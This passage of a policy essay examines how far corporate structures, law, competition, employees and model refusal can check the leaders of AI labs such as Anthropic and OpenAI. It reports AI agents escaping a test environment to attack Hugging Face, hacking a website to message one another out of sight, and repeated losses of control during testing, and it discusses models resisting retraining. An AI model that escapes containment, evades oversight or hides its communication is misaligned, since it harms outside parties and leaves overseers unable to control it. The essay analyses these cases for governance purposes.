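The trust's directors are also freer to go against the trustees' wishes than OpenAI's directors are to go against the foundation's. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation too, but its charter doesn't require directors to ignore profit when safety is at stake. They must balance the same three interests in every decision, with no guidance on how much weight to give each.

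The trust's majority on Anthropic's board was thin in 2026. In April Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the trust now made up most of the board. Fried and Reiter list the four as Reed Hastings, Jay Kreps, Vas Narasimhan and Daniela Amodei, so the majority included one of the executives it was supposed to oversee. Kreps left on 22 May. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, calculated in a forum comment that this left the board split three to three between the trust's appointees and the stockholders'. The new arrangement fixes part of the problem, because Daniela Amodei will hold one of the seats that shareholders fill. But according to KSL, she will also sit on the committee that nominates directors. Anthropic can put her there because Nasdaq exempts a "controlled company" from the usual rule that such a committee be independent.

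The trustees have changed too. They serve one-year terms and choose their successors in consultation with Anthropic. The first five included Paul Christiano, one of the three people Yudkowsky thought in 2017 that a sound project might rely on. By mid-2026, Kingston counted only three trustees: the global health leader Neil Buddy Shah, the national security expert Richard Fontaine and the former US Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke. Two of them are enough to choose most of the board.

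Kingston thought the three covered foreign policy and economic disruption well, but alignment and loss of control less well. He acknowledged that Bernanke had endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, so at least one of them already knows of the danger. But the "adequate" level requires everyone in command to fully understand how difficult alignment is, and distinguished outsiders may not understand it that well.

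### The shareholders' power to remove the trust

A large enough majority of stockholders can also overrule the trustees by amending the trust without their consent, and so could presumably remove them and their directors. The trust's legal advisers called this "a kind of failsafe" and said that the required majority would rise over time. As of May 2026, when Fried and Reiter wrote, Anthropic had not disclosed the percentage or published the trust agreement. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a forum post written before the share sale, complained that Anthropic had never publicly shown that the trust could do anything stockholders didn't like.

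The trust's security depends heavily on whether the founders' new Class F share counts towards this majority. If it does, public shareholders could never remove the trust by themselves, since they have only 49.9% of the votes. The founders could remove it with the support of about half of the Class A votes if the threshold is 75%, or about 70% of them if it is 85%. The trust would therefore be safe from investors as long as four founders supported it, but much less safe from the founders. If the Class F share does not count, investors who want faster growth have a far better chance of removing the trust against the founders' wishes.

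Fried and Reiter, who write mainly about risks to investors, like the shareholders' power to remove trustees because it should stop the trustees from doing something rash, though they admit it also makes the trustees more likely to do too little. They expect that shareholders wouldn't use it if humanity were really at risk, partly for fear of public criticism. That may be too hopeful, because in a real dispute the shareholders would probably not agree that humanity was at risk, and the evidence might be confidential.

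### Broken oversight or an ordinary quarrel

How worrying this is depends partly on what the 2023 crisis was about. Companies often dismiss their chief executives, and some boards do it badly. The closest precedent Fried and Reiter found was at Ben & Jerry's, an ice cream maker. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it let independent directors protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 they announced that the company would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value, and in 2022 it gave the licensee the permanent right to sell the ice cream in Israel. Directors who have a mission and don't answer to investors can evidently cause a crisis in any industry.

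Nor has anyone demonstrated that the crisis at OpenAI harmed safety. The board never accused Altman of releasing a dangerous model. Fried and Reiter think OpenAI may well have become less safe, because Altman stayed while most of the directors and, later, safety-minded researchers left. But nobody knows what the old board would have done with another three years. Sutskever and Murati started companies of their own, which may have spread their caution to more labs or simply added competitors to the race. Fried and Reiter also allow that the directors may have fired Altman because they didn't like him. (Fried has served as an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected with one of the disputes in the paper.)

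The crisis gives reason to worry because it happened in a week when nothing dangerous was under way. OpenAI had three chief executives in five days, and nearly all the staff had rejected the board. If a model in training had got onto the internet that Sunday, as one did in September 2026, somebody would have had to decide whether to stop the run, what to tell the authorities and whether to shut other systems down. Shear had the title of chief executive but the staff were loyal to Altman, so an engineer might have waited to see which of them won. OpenAI's present safety framework leaves the final decision to the chief executive and lets the board reverse it, so a similar crisis now would put both the decision and any reversal in doubt.

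The crisis is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI became less safe, but good evidence that a board's legal right to stop a lab may be useless if the staff oppose it. In 2023 the board was known to have the right to dismiss Altman, but nobody knew whether the staff would accept his dismissal.

The power of OpenAI's employees over its board also complicates the demand for trustworthy command, because four wiser directors would have received the same letter. If the four were wrong about Altman, the employees corrected the mistake within a week, while Musk's lawsuit took nearly two years and ended because he had missed a deadline. But employees with this power can overrule a sensible board as easily as a reckless one, and they are more likely to use it when their own shares are at stake.

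### What an untested structure proves

Anthropic's arrangement has not been through anything like this. Its defenders can fairly say that the founders voluntarily gave outsiders the power to choose most of the board, which people who simply wanted control would have been less likely to do. The founders have also pledged to give 80% of their stakes in the company to charity, which makes it less likely that they want a weak board in order to get rich. These are modest reasons to trust their intentions at the time. The pledge is little evidence of whether they like power, and the 50.1% share does not suggest that they are eager to give it up.

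A lack of visible conflict is poor evidence that the structure would work. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a serious conflict between the trust and the founders arises in one year out of ten. A trust certain to lose every such conflict would still have a 73% chance of getting through its first three years without one. Ben & Jerry's directors and Unilever settled their differences in private for about two decades before their arrangement broke down in public.

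Fried told Gioino that other companies might copy Anthropic's structure if it works for 10 or 15 years. That is a sensible standard for an investor, but frontier labs may face their most dangerous decisions much sooner.

Some weaknesses in the trust's control are visible without a test. If the trust's directors dismissed Amodei, he and the other founders would still have their 50.1%, the right to fill three board seats and probably the loyalty of much of the staff. A rival could offer all of them jobs, as Microsoft did in 2023. The trustees know this, which may make them reluctant to use their power even when they should. It would therefore be strong evidence of the trust's authority if it removed a director whom the founders wanted to keep, or if its directors delayed a profitable model over Amodei's objections, and the staff kept working. Until something like this happens, the share classes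 are evidence of who may give orders at Anthropic, but not of whether people would follow them.

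## How far law, competition and refusal can replace trust in a lab's leaders

The best remaining argument against demanding trustworthy command is that nobody needs to trust a lab's leaders if other people can reliably stop them. James Madison argued in *Federalist No. 51* (1788) that a constitution should set officials' ambitions against one another, since a country can't count on having angels in office. By the same reasoning, a society can tolerate an ambitious or careless chief executive at a lab as long as courts, rivals, engineers and perhaps the AI itself can refuse to go along.

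Relying on law, competition and refusal instead of trust in a lab's leaders is attractive. These checks outlast a change of leadership, whereas each new chief executive has to earn trust afresh. Outsiders don't have to solve Yudkowsky's problem of how to recognise good judgement about alignment. No single check has to be very good either. If four independent checks each stop half of a lab's bad decisions, only about 6% get past all four.

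A check on a lab's leaders works better when the people it relies on know what the lab is doing and can act quickly, and when the leaders can't disable it.

### Courts and attorneys general

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the July attack on Hugging Face. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance, a legal term for harm to a whole community. The defendants also include the OpenAI Foundation.

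According to the complaint, OpenAI missed or ignored signs for weeks that its agents had escaped their test environment, and learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later. A state can hardly learn of an escape before the lab does. Bonta's office also alleges that OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that this count comes from OpenAI's own reports. The suit accuses the company of stonewalling investigators, according to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026). OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had published detailed technical and independent reports, and that the state was singling it out over a problem every major lab has found (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*,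 2026).

The attack lasted about two and a half days. Bonta served a subpoena in October and sued nearly four months after OpenAI disclosed the attack, and no court has ruled yet. He wants a judge to order changes at the company and make it give up any profits from the conduct. He is also asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents once against both named defendants, the total would be $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI, but courts can count violations in other ways and reach far larger sums. The suit can't stop an attack in progress, though it may frighten other labs into better monitoring.

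The attorneys general had more influence in 2025, when OpenAI wanted to restructure. OpenAI is based in California and incorporated in Delaware, so those two states' attorneys general could complicate or even halt the restructuring, The San Francisco Standard reported in *California puts OpenAI on notice about ‘serious concerns’ with ChatGPT’s safety* (2025). They met OpenAI's lawyers and demanded information about its precautions, but Bonta, California's attorney general, left it to the company to decide how to make ChatGPT safer.

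California Attorney General Bonta announced concessions from OpenAI after about a year and a half of investigation and negotiation. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025) lists concessions on the use of charitable assets, the priority of safety, and OpenAI's staying in California. About nine months after the announcement, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. A coalition has since asked Bonta, in a letter publicised by the Economic Security Project, to examine whether the OpenAI foundation's oversight is independent. Even if he does, this kind of supervision can't extend to Anthropic, Google or xAI, because none of them began as a charity.

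### Emergency orders and pending bills

Governments can move much faster than courts. In June 2026 the Trump administration imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models from the public, then rescinded them by the end of the month. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that lawmakers from both parties demanded to know the legal basis. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* reports that five Democratic senators later called the administration's approach "ad hoc and unpredictable" and asked for a statute.

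So officials can already interrupt a lab's business, perhaps too easily. But the power to restrict access works best on models they know about, and it depends on the goodwill and competence of whoever holds it.

In September the heads of the leading AI companies signed an accord with President Trump on safety. It is voluntary and relies largely on measures such as internal and external audits, as the Associated Press explained in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Congress is considering three stronger proposals, none of them law:

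| Bill | Status in early December 2026 | What the government could block | Who would test models |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | In the House since July; the November revision has no Republican sponsor | Development that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk" (July version) | Independent organisations |
| MONITOR Act | In the Senate since 3 December | The release of an advanced model without prior approval | Independent organisations |
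| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican sponsor | The release of a model that seems unacceptably dangerous, and in an emergency more than that | Government evaluators inside the companies |

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) rates the SAFE AI bill the strongest. Under the bill, evaluators would test models both before a company used them internally and before release. CAISI, the federal government's AI testing centre, could limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow and require a stated level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. The bill would also introduce civil penalties and leave states free to adopt stricter rules, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

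Whether laws like these cover the decisions that matter depends on small details. The July version of FRONTIER covers a developer as soon as it starts training a large enough model, according to Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). A narrower proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown and fine a company $20 million a day for defying it. But it covers only systems that a company offers to others, and excludes incidents during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the Hugging Face attack began inside a test, with a model OpenAI had not released. The bill might therefore not have applied to that attack, which OpenAI disclosed two days before the sponsors introduced it.

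Time is a bigger problem. SAFE AI would give the commerce secretary emergency powers almost at once, but most of its measures would start only after 18 months. If Congress passed it on the first day of its new session in January 2027, those measures would start in July 2028. Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, thinks AIs may be able to do essentially all the work of building their successors as early as the summer of 2027. Trump has called the idea that AI will destroy the world a "hoax", so a bill might also need enough votes to override his veto.

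Wiblin puts more hope in California, whose governor has proposed letting the state order emergency shutdowns, requiring kill switches that a company's own AIs can't compromise, and limiting how much computing power a lab may use for automated AI research. These are recommendations to the legislature, which returns on 7 December.

Although a lab's leaders can't repeal a law, they can help write it. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than FRONTIER and thought it might make dangerous releases legally harder to prevent than they are today. On 30 November, Amodei published much tougher proposals, including government authority to block unsafe models and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help develop its successors.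 If the October draft was a mistake, Anthropic largely corrected it. Even so, within about six weeks the company's leaders had proposed two quite different versions of the law that would restrain them.

These limits are not inherent in law. Kwon and Casper point out that American nuclear plants have on-site government inspectors with real-time access to monitoring data, and that drug companies must submit trial protocols before testing begins. A legislature could require the same of AI labs, but as of December 2026 no American legislature had done so.

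### Rivals and the cost of caution

The leading labs were very close in late 2026, at least in their public models. *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026*, from the research group Epoch AI, reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, had scored 174 on an index that combines many benchmarks, five points above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so Anthropic had a lead of roughly four months. By 17 November, about a week after Fable 5.2's release, Epoch was reporting that OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it.

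This kind of parity limits what one lab can do alone. A chief executive who tried to dictate terms to customers would lose them to an equally good product, and one who tried to seize power would face a rival with similar tools. The protection is thinner than the number of AI companies suggests, though. Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently, gave Fable 5.2 a score of 65 on its own index in November, against 44 for Meta's Muse Wonder. (Meta had a more capable version that this score doesn't cover.)

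Public scores are also weak evidence about the models that matter most for a power grab. Axios reported in November that OpenAI and Anthropic both hold models far more powerful than the ones they sell. If one lab's best internal model were three months ahead of its public one and the other's were nine months ahead, a tie in public scores would hide a six-month gap. A leader could hide such a lead simply by delaying a release.

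Competition can also make leaders less careful. Senator Adam Schiff, who wrote the MONITOR Act, told a technology summit in October that there was "too much of a collective action problem" for voluntary rules to hold. According to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*, he reasoned that a company that puts safety first risks falling behind the others, so each has a reason to go faster than all of them would like.

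Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes Amodei's November announcement that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the longest stage of building its next model, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. At the usual rate of progress, models gain about 1.6 points on Epoch's index in six weeks, a third of the lead that Fable 5.2 briefly had. Anthropic's leaders chose to delay, and nothing in the market would have stopped them from keeping to the original schedule.

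Many people in the industry seem to agree that it can't slow itself down. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, signed a statement called Pacing the Frontier. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. People at the most successful companies would have little reason to ask for this if competition alone made labs careful.

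### Employees who refuse or speak out

Employees see far more of a lab's work than any regulator or rival, and they can refuse an order as soon as they hear it. This gave OpenAI's staff the power to bring back a chief executive in 2023, and in principle staff could use the same power to stop one.

A single resignation can also add to the pressure on lawmakers. In September 2026 a researcher left Anthropic and warned on X that AI could "kill us all in a decade". WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) lists the resignation among the events that put Congress under pressure that month. But people who resign lose their access, and the lab then has one fewer person worried about the risks.

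Staying and speaking out is riskier. In May, OpenAI agents hacked a German website and turned it into a message board for one another. The public heard of it only in September, when Reuters reported that OpenAI officials had known for weeks and "kept it under wraps" (quoted in Irwin 2026, *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*). One of the three employees OpenAI fired in October disputed the company's explanation, saying they believed it had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests (quoted in Hashim and Irwin 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*). Outsiders can't easily tell who is right, but colleagues wondering whether to report something will notice the firings either way.

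Legal protection would help, but it is patchy. California has some, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January, has none. Connecticut's new law concentrates on whistleblowers and internal reporting channels, as Tam explains in *United States*. In Congress, Representative Jay Obernolte's AI Whistleblower Protection Act has been in committee since May 2025, without a meeting to amend it or vote on it. Even an excellent law mostly compensates people after a company has retaliated, and it can't restore their inside view of the next model.

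Automation threatens the staff's power to refuse more than weak laws do. At OpenAI's ratio of 5.7 agent workdays to each human one, people account for about 15% of the research organisation's workdays. If 90% of the researchers had walked out in 2023, nearly all the research would have stopped. The same walkout now would remove about 13% of the workdays. The loss in research would be much larger than that, because an agent's workday is worth less than a person's and somebody has to direct the agents. But that loss shrinks as agents need less direction. A leader who keeps automating will eventually be able to ignore a strike, even without intending to weaken the staff.

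Employees will also know less, because they won't notice anything odd in code they no longer write or read.

### Models that refuse their developers

If AI does the work that engineers used to do, perhaps it can also refuse to help with an illegitimate power grab, as they could. The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 is the clearest attempt at this. It asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that such power grabs have always needed, and to refuse to help even if Anthropic asks. In the most extreme attempts to take control of a society, Claude must refuse whatever the argument for helping.

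Claude is supposed to judge legitimacy by considering whether someone is gaining power through a fair process or through fraud and coercion, whether courts, elections or a free press can still hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly.

A model's refusal would be a faster check than any other, since it comes before the act. It also reaches places that regulators don't, because the model is present wherever someone uses it. But the model may not recognise a plot, since a chief executive can divide it into tasks that look innocent one at a time, or lie about what they are for. If a plot takes 20 tasks and the model has an independent 10% chance of recognising each one as suspicious, it would refuse at least once about 88% of the time. But if only the plotter sees the refusal, they can reword the request and try again. A refusal is far more useful if it also alerts somebody else.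 Under Anthropic's constitution, however, Claude should, at least for now, all but rule out reporting wrongdoing to outsiders without authorisation, because Anthropic doesn't yet trust Claude's judgement enough.

Refusal has a more basic weakness, because the people Claude might have to refuse also control its training. They can rewrite its constitution or train another model without one. A model's habit of refusing is no harder to remove if it is sincere. Labs already have ordinary reasons to make models without a constitution, and California's complaint alleges that OpenAI deliberately omits or removes safeguards while experimenting with and training its systems.

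Anthropic could in theory train Claude to resist such changes, but under the constitution, Claude should withdraw its help and become passive if Anthropic itself engages in extreme misconduct. It should not lie, sabotage the work, copy itself elsewhere or resist retraining. Anthropic has a good reason for this limit, because nobody yet knows how to build a model that resists only people who have taken control illegitimately. A model that resists retraining whenever it considers its developer illegitimate would also resist when it was wrong, or when its values had turned out badly and it sincerely believed them to be good.

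So refusal by models isn't enough on its own. Refusal would seriously hinder a rogue executive if changing the constitution or training a model without safeguards required several people's consent, and if outside auditors tested the models the lab uses internally as well as the ones it sells. But most of the protection would then come from those people and auditors. Without them, refusal constrains junior employees, customers and perhaps a hurried chief executive, but not one who is prepared to retrain the model.

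### Four checks against four dangers

The checks have different strengths, and the table gives a rough judgement of each as it stood in late 2026.

| Check | Misuse | Internal use | Power grabs | Board crises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Useful for public releases, weak when the government is the customer | Weak, because officials know mainly what labs report | Strong against a company that an alert state catches early, weak against a head of state | Slow |
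| Competition | Weak, since a refused customer can go elsewhere | Often harmful, because it rewards haste | Strong while rivals are close | Favours the staff, who can leave together |
| Staff | Moderate | Probably the strongest check, but weakening | Strong while a plotter needs people | Decisive, for better or worse |
| Models | Good against many ordinary requests | Weak where labs remove the safeguards | Promising if the plotter can't retrain them | Very little |

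Models score worst on board crises because they depend on other people to tell them who is in charge. During OpenAI's board crisis in November 2023, an AI system could have worked out whose orders counted no better than a junior engineer could.

The column for internal use is the most worrying, because the best check in it is the staff, and the labs are replacing them with AI agents as fast as they can.

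The checks also fail together, so the 6% figure is much too low. Regulators, rivals and most employees can act only on decisions they hear about. Suppose the executives have trained the model not to object, and news of a bad decision gets beyond them 40% of the time. If each of the other three groups then has an even chance of stopping the decision, the checks would stop 35% of bad decisions and miss 65%. Raising each group's chance to 75% would increase the share stopped only to 39%. Getting the news out 80% of the time instead would increase it to 70%.

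These figures are invented, but they show where the argument for replacing trust is weakest. Stronger penalties and closer rivals help little while a lab's leaders decide what everyone else finds out. Inspectors whose access executives can't withdraw would do more to make trust unnecessary, but the inspectors now inside the labs are there because the leaders agreed to let them in.
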